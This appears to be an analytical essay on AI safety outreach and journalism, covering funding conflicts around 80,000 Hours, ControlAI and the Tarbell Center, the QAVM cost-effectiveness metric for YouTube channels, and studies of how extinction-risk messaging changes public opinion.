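An accurate video can still send people in a direction that others in the field think is harmful. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some safety groups wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others mainly wanted people to realise that time might be running out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the paper that many people in AI safety risk being too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

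80,000 Hours faced this disagreement when it launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel about the risks of advanced AI. The first video retold AI 2027, a scenario that could end in human extinction. An academic who had once written a report with OpenAI staff followed the links under the video to the charity's job board, and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The charity's article on whether to work at such companies was harder to find. He thought if 1% of viewers considered changing career, tens of thousands of people might follow the same links.

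His objection came partly from experience. Working with OpenAI's researchers had made him trust the company more, and he suspected that their joint report had made others trust it too. He later learned that OpenAI's leaders had been putting clauses into contracts that could strip departing staff of their equity for criticising the company. He also argued that some safety work had helped companies sell products and build more capable systems. As alternatives to removing every such job, he suggested that the charity label them as high-risk, keep them off the top of the list in the week of a new video, or make readers answer a few questions first.

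Another critic went further and called it unethical to advertise any job at a company trying to build superintelligence. He argued that if nobody can align such a system, safety teams only give the public a false sense of security.

80,000 Hours replied that the only jobs it lists at the leading AI companies are ones it thinks can really contribute to safety, not ones developing more powerful AI. It also said that it would not post a harmful job in the hope that a well-meaning person would do less damage in it. This answers the charge that the charity knowingly recruits people to speed AI up, but not the academic's fear that people in safety jobs would end up helping to do so anyway.

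The best general reply is that people can explain a danger together while disagreeing about the remedy, as doctors do. AISafety.info does this by not advocating particular policies. But viewers who have just learned that they might die will ask what to do, and a creator gives them a kind of answer by linking to a job board, a petition or nothing at all.

Other critics would prefer a different subject. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions, both hopeful and fearful, drive too much of the debate. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is the environmental damage AI companies do. On this view, even communicators who honestly warn of disaster may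 be helping to promote the industry.

Marx has a point about companies that advertise how frightening their products are. But it is hard to explain all warnings about extinction as marketing when political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI spend money attacking people who give those warnings.

### Long odds and borrowed audiences

Communication is a competitive field in which success is rare. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which YouTuber was Generation Z's most wanted career. Because of this competition, it recommends most creative careers less often than journalism. It also warns that people in the most competitive fields, such as film, may spend much of their careers making whatever sells rather than covering the ideas they think most important.

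However, it thinks that someone on course to reach the top should often continue. People who fail can still use skills such as marketing and public relations in well-paid business jobs, though AI safety gains little if they do.

Organisations can avoid the long odds of building an audience by paying people who already have one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. So a campaigner who is good at finding and briefing creators may reach far more people than one who starts a channel. However, viewers may wonder whether a paid creator means what they say.

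### Who pays the speaker

Green is a helpful test because he took ControlAI's money and still wasn't convinced. Asked about the sponsorship, he said he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with guests including critics of AI hype and a co-author of MIRI's book. ControlAI seems to have paid for an episode without buying his opinion. The blog fromjason.xyz still accused him of promoting the book and repeating arguments that AI executives use to win favourable regulation.

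A sponsor also depends on the creator's reputation, which it can't control. In August 2026 Green apologised for relying too heavily on ChatGPT as a research aid and said he would pause making videos (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m mortified’*). The apology had nothing to do with ControlAI, but it may make some viewers trust his earlier videos about AI less.

Journalism raises a harder problem, because readers expect reporters to be independent. The Tarbell Center, which runs the fellowship for AI reporters, has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave 89% of it, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave 8%. Both men are major donors to AI safety and early investors in Anthropic, which any AI reporter has to cover.

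Tarbell's influence is about to grow. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) reported in October that Tarbell would spend the $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027, including grants to newsrooms. This is almost two-fifths of all the money Tarbell had received. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, complains that Tarbell chooses and pays reporters and places them in leading newsrooms for up to two years. It describes the result as a horror film about a promising technology.

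Critics can point to Tarbell's own recruiting. Its notice to effective altruists, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, said that journalists can hold AI companies to account and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Most editors would be happy with the first aim, but the second sounds more like campaigning.

The best evidence in Tarbell's favour comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research and has been interviewed by Tarbell fellows. He wrote that they often ask better questions than their senior colleagues and make far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he deals with. They had read the papers and pressed him on the limits of the work. Hobbhahn has given Tarbell money, so he is not a neutral judge, but he was praising reporters for challenging his own side. The fellows also work under editors at the host newsroom,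 who have their own reputations to protect. Neither point rules out a subtler bias, in which a funder doesn't interfere with any story but decides which subjects get a full-time reporter.

That bias isn't unique to AI safety, and a reporter who refused money from anyone with a view on AI would have few funders left. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's deals with news organisations, including one that paid for Axios to expand into new cities. OpenAI also supports a programme that gives grants and engineering help to newspapers, including The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of pushing "extinction narratives". The Center also pays reporters, up to $25,000 each, with money from funders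 including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and asks each reporter to plan how the findings will reach communities and policymakers.

Secret payments are worse, because the audience can't take them into account. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles about AI. Some articles defended selling advanced chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't say that anyone had paid for them. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

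Many of the posts sent readers through the same tracking address, which the investigation traced to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. The investigation found at least two dozen AI campaigns this way. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, so a few of the payments may have supported the case for caution. The tracking links are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show who paid for each one, and the company declined to comment. Model Republic isn't neutral either, since its publisher is The Midas Project, a watchdog group that scrutinises AI companies.

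Creators who take money from the Future of Life Institute have to disclose it, unlike those in the campaigns that Model Republic describes. Disclosure lets viewers discount what they hear, and some will, which is a risk for anyone whose plan depends on viewers' trust.

### Is AI journalism already crowded?

Even honest and accurate work adds little if someone else would have done it. In a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter, doubted whether AI journalism needed more money, or whether people trying to enter it even needed fellowships. He wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he never had trouble finding material.

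His doubt was mild. In the same review he said that journalism in general needs to improve, that a fairly small sum can help a reporter get started, and that he would be fine with Tarbell getting a good deal more. But he wrote this almost a year before Tarbell announced its $10 million plan, and the creator fellowships have also expanded since then, so the field is probably more crowded now.

Hobbhahn's experience suggests one answer. A careful reporter can improve on the existing coverage even if there is plenty of it. Another answer is to reach people whom that coverage misses, because one more English-language video about a widely covered Anthropic paper will mostly compete with the others. Janet Oganah, the Frame fellow known as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, and that her followers include people in East Africa and the African diaspora.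 They might not otherwise hear about AI safety at all.

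## What has been measured about the effects of outreach

Some of this dispute is about facts that can be checked, including whether people who watch a video about AI risk do anything afterwards, whether those who join the field would have joined anyway, whether hearing about extinction changes people's opinions, and whether it crowds out their other worries. Funders and researchers have begun to collect data on these questions, mostly since 2025. The most detailed figures, though, are for how long people watch, which is much easier to measure.

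### Viewing time per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared about ten channels. They counted viewer-minutes (one minute of video watched by one person) and then adjusted them for quality:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the viewing time. Abramovitch used a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed, based on conversations with creators, that people watch 33% of a video on average. When creators sent their own data, he used that instead.

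The last three terms are ratings he chose himself. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and higher for people who have more influence or are more likely to work on the problem. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity compares a video with the average Robert Miles video, which scores 1. A video scores 0.1 if you would trade ten minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video. Alignment of message, which is unrelated to the alignment problem, runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the rater most wants people to hear.

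Abramovitch and Chen then divided by cost. They included the market value of unpaid time and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors.

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Drew Spartz's channel AI Species and the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution were among the top performers. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than short clips and long podcasts.

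This ranking depends heavily on the unit used. Michael Dickens, who commented on the study, recalculated it in plain views per dollar, and short TikTok clips posted by the film-maker Michaël Trazzi came first by a wide margin. The table shows Dickens's figures beside the costs that Abramovitch and Chen counted.

| Channel | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | $24,000 | 217 |
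| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000 | 35 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

At least one row is badly wrong. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast itself had about a million. If the $500,000 cost is right, the podcast got about 2 views per dollar instead of 35.

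Abramovitch and Chen also estimated how many viewer-minutes a dollar would buy without a channel. Paying people the global average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10. YouTube advertising would buy about 8, as would a Super Bowl advertisement, though the Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if an American viewer counts triple. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video. The channels still look far better, but much of the gap comes from the ratings.

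### Robert Miles's score

Abramovitch first estimated that Miles's channel had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. That is three or four times as much as advertising would buy. He rated Miles's audience at 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition and alignment is also set at 1, so the score is 31.6 × 12, or about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar.

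Rational Animations, the channel Miles narrates for, got an audience rating of 4. If Miles had also got a 4, his score would be about 126, below the range for good channels, even with the same videos and viewers.

Abramovitch gave several reasons for the figure of 12. When he asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, they all mentioned Miles first. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile and like technical problems, so they are the kind of people who might become researchers. He also noted that average income in the US is about seven times the world average, which makes 12 less extreme than it sounds.

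But about 46 of the 50 were people he met at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a local social evening, and the other four worked in AI safety. Abramovitch accepted that this biased the sample. Trazzi added that Miles comes to mind first because for years he was almost the only person doing this. Fame among people who already care about AI safety is some evidence of a valuable audience, but it is hard to turn that evidence into a number.

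Miles disputed the other inputs. His watch-time figures, including Computerphile, total about 144 million minutes, and he put his total funding at about $300,000. He therefore gets 479 minutes per dollar and, with the rating of 12, about 5,700 QAVM. That estimate is too high because it leaves out Computerphile's production costs and the value of Miles's unpaid time, which the original $1 million was meant to cover. Still, reasonable estimates for the best-known channel in the field could range from 126 to several thousand QAVM.

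### Trazzi's objections

Trazzi complained that the study had missed about nine-tenths of the viewing time on his TikTok clips and had overstated his costs. He had worked four weeks at $2,000 a week, he said, so the cost was $8,000. On his figures the clips went from 18 QAVM per dollar to 389. (He later described the 18 as plain viewer-minutes, which fits the arithmetic better. If so, the 389 has no quality adjustment in it either.)

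Abramovitch replied that he had counted everyone's unpaid time as a cost, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. He said Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, which made the cost $26,000. He also said he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes and received only views. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 figure and supplied a corrected total of 4.15 million minutes, which gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

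The remaining disagreement was over the quality rating. Abramovitch had given the clips 0.1 overall, partly because Trazzi was mostly posting excerpts from other people's interviews. Trazzi first gave them 2. After another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much, he halved his fidelity rating, which lowered his overall rating to 1. The clips therefore score 16 QAVM per dollar with Abramovitch's rating and 160 with Trazzi's, and better data on views wouldn't resolve the difference.

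Spartz suggested measuring an audience less personally, by the price advertisers pay to reach it. He said a view of a short clip earns a tenth to a hundredth as much as a view of a long video. This is a useful check, but advertisers pay to reach people who buy things, so they would pay little to reach a poor student who might become an excellent researcher.

Chen had more confidence in the ranking of the channels than in the value of one QAVM, and thought it was good to have "some made-up numbers". He also has a stake in the results because he helps run Manifund, a funding site. In Chen and Abramovitch's newsletter edition of the study, he says that AI safety videos are among the most popular projects on Manifund and that it might fund more of them.

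For someone choosing a career, the biggest gap in the table may be the channels it leaves out. Abramovitch and Chen studied creators who had kept going and found some audience, but the average return on starting a channel also depends on the people who spent a year on one and gave up.

### What happened to AI in Context

80,000 Hours expected the first big video on its channel, AI in Context, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The video, about the AI 2027 scenario, had 8.9 million by December 2025. A second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million. The channel has also published unusually full accounts of its costs.

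The videos cost about $160,000 and $174,000, including staff time, or $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched. In Abramovitch's units, the first got over 500 viewer-minutes per dollar and the second about 150, before any quality rating. The second video's return was less than a third of the first's, though the same team used much the same process. Some of that drop is regression to the mean after a hit, and the first video had also had three more months to collect views. The charity could also announce the first video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, which a new creator can't do.

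80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. If the lowest estimate is right, the equivalent of an hour's reading costs about $33 through the first video and $117 through the second. The charity thought even these costs were fairly cheap compared with other programmes it considers worthwhile. But it said it had no good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour, and its video team called this their biggest open question.

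### From watching to acting

Several critics of the QAVM study said that viewing time is the wrong measure, because funders don't pay for these videos just to keep people watching. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted career changes, protests and letters to governments. He argued that longer viewing is a fair proxy for these outcomes, since hardly anyone changes their life because of a one-minute clip.

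As a counterexample, Trazzi cited a video that a small channel called Siliconversations made for ControlAI about how quickly viewers could email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to the first video being entirely about sending the email, whereas most videos leave the request for the end or put it in a link.

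Siliconversations' video drew more than 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or about one email for every 40 views. The share of viewers who wrote may be smaller, because one person can send several emails. ControlAI (2026) reports that over 30,000 people in the US and UK used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers, about five each. If Siliconversations' viewers did the same, about 400 of them acted, or one in 200, which is still a good response for a YouTube video.

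ControlAI gets most of its viewers through other people's channels, and by January 2026 it had published 14 videos with creators who had over 20 million subscribers between them.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that the more than 10,000 emails sent by the group's British subscribers directly won 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters, at most one per 1,000 emails. By contrast, about half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed in person went on to support it. The emails may have made some of those lawmakers more willing to meet, so this comparison may slightly understate the effect of mass outreach. Still, most of the measured political success came from a staff of fewer than 15 talking to politicians, which is also communications work but doesn't require a public audience.

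Support also does not amount to a law. ControlAI lists two House of Lords debates among its results, and one of its supporters has proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security.

### Who joins because of it

The leverage argument depends on how many recruits would not have entered the field without the communicator. A good survey would ask a random sample of people working in AI safety how they first heard of it, what persuaded them, and what they would probably be doing otherwise. The people arguing about YouTube channels had much rougher evidence.

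Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. In its pitch for a creator fellowship, Mox credits Miles with "dozens of career changes". Trazzi has met several people in the field who said they discovered it through his podcast.

These stories are probably true, and they could matter more than all the viewer-minutes. If "dozens" means 36, each career change cost about $28,000 at Abramovitch's estimate of $1 million, or $56,000 if half of those people would have come anyway. Both figures are less than a year's pay for the most junior Tarbell fellow. Counting only the three people Abramovitch heard from, the cost is over $330,000 each. People remember the video that introduced them to an idea much better than they can guess what they would have done without it. Someone who enjoyed Computerphile in 2017 might well have come across AI safety by 2020 without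 it.

### Changing minds

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic surveyed 10,000 people in the US, UK, France, Germany and Poland, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. Respondents expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and preventing pandemics, whereas many people in AI safety fear that it will make pandemics easier to engineer.

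Communicators could respond to that last place by trying to raise concern about extinction or by talking about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) favour talking about something else. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concrete harms mobilise the public better than extinction does. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. This is useful to communicators who just want more people to demand regulation, but the choice is harder for those who want a worldwide halt, because voters worried about their jobs may be satisfied with a law about jobs.

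Extinction arguments can still shift the views of people who sit down and listen to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

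Participants' average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one step, because people chose among seven ranges. Of the 89 participants, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, though ten people are too few to show much. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Soares might reasonably be pleased with that, but anyone who worries about message fidelity may be uneasy that the people who knew least became so much more confident in about an hour.

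The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about the book. The second survey came right after the event, so Kestin and Soares can't say how much of the change lasted.

In a smaller test of written arguments, Noah Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts on AI risk. After about three minutes' reading, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of regulation. But Wilson had no control group, and he asked people how the text had changed their views, which made it obvious what answer he hoped for. He describes a "moderate" effect on concern, but the statistic he cites measures how much the four texts differed in their effect on concern, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A story about gradually losing control did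 best, which would support Spartz's view, but a larger trial might not reproduce that result.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles in newspapers, has tried to measure lasting changes in opinion. Its founder reports that, on average, 22% of people surveyed changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept the new view. He estimates that the group's coverage has persuaded 1.8 million people. This second figure relies mostly on newspaper circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never read the article about AI. He acknowledges that the estimate may be too high.

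The best experiment tested a common criticism of outreach, that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or treating people unfairly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI, some of them about catastrophe. The sample size comes from a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

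This is strong evidence against distraction among individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question, because politicians have limited time and funders have limited budgets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim of distraction largely unsupported in the wider debate too, since attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown.

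Karnofsky feared a different harm, that people would hear how powerful AI could become and want their own country to build it first. Neither the Harvard survey nor Wilson's included a question about this. Most of Wilson's readers said they wanted more regulation, which is mildly reassuring. But Karnofsky was mainly worried about national security officials, who may react very differently from 100 members of the public.

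### Is there a similar measure for research?

No equivalent of the QAVM exists for direct research. Abramovitch and Chen started with videos because their costs and audiences are easy to find, and hoped to evaluate training programmes, policy work and research papers later. A commenter pointed them to estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety as a whole, including one in years of healthy life per $1,000. Those estimates don't compare individual organisations, so a donor can't use them to choose between a particular research group and a particular channel.

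Counting papers and citations per dollar would repeat the mistake of counting views, because a much-cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer, and an obscure one might give a company the test it needs. Chen suggested asking grant-makers what they would pay for one QAVM. They could price a research paper the same way, which would let outreach and research be compared in dollars, though the prices would reflect what grant-makers already believe.
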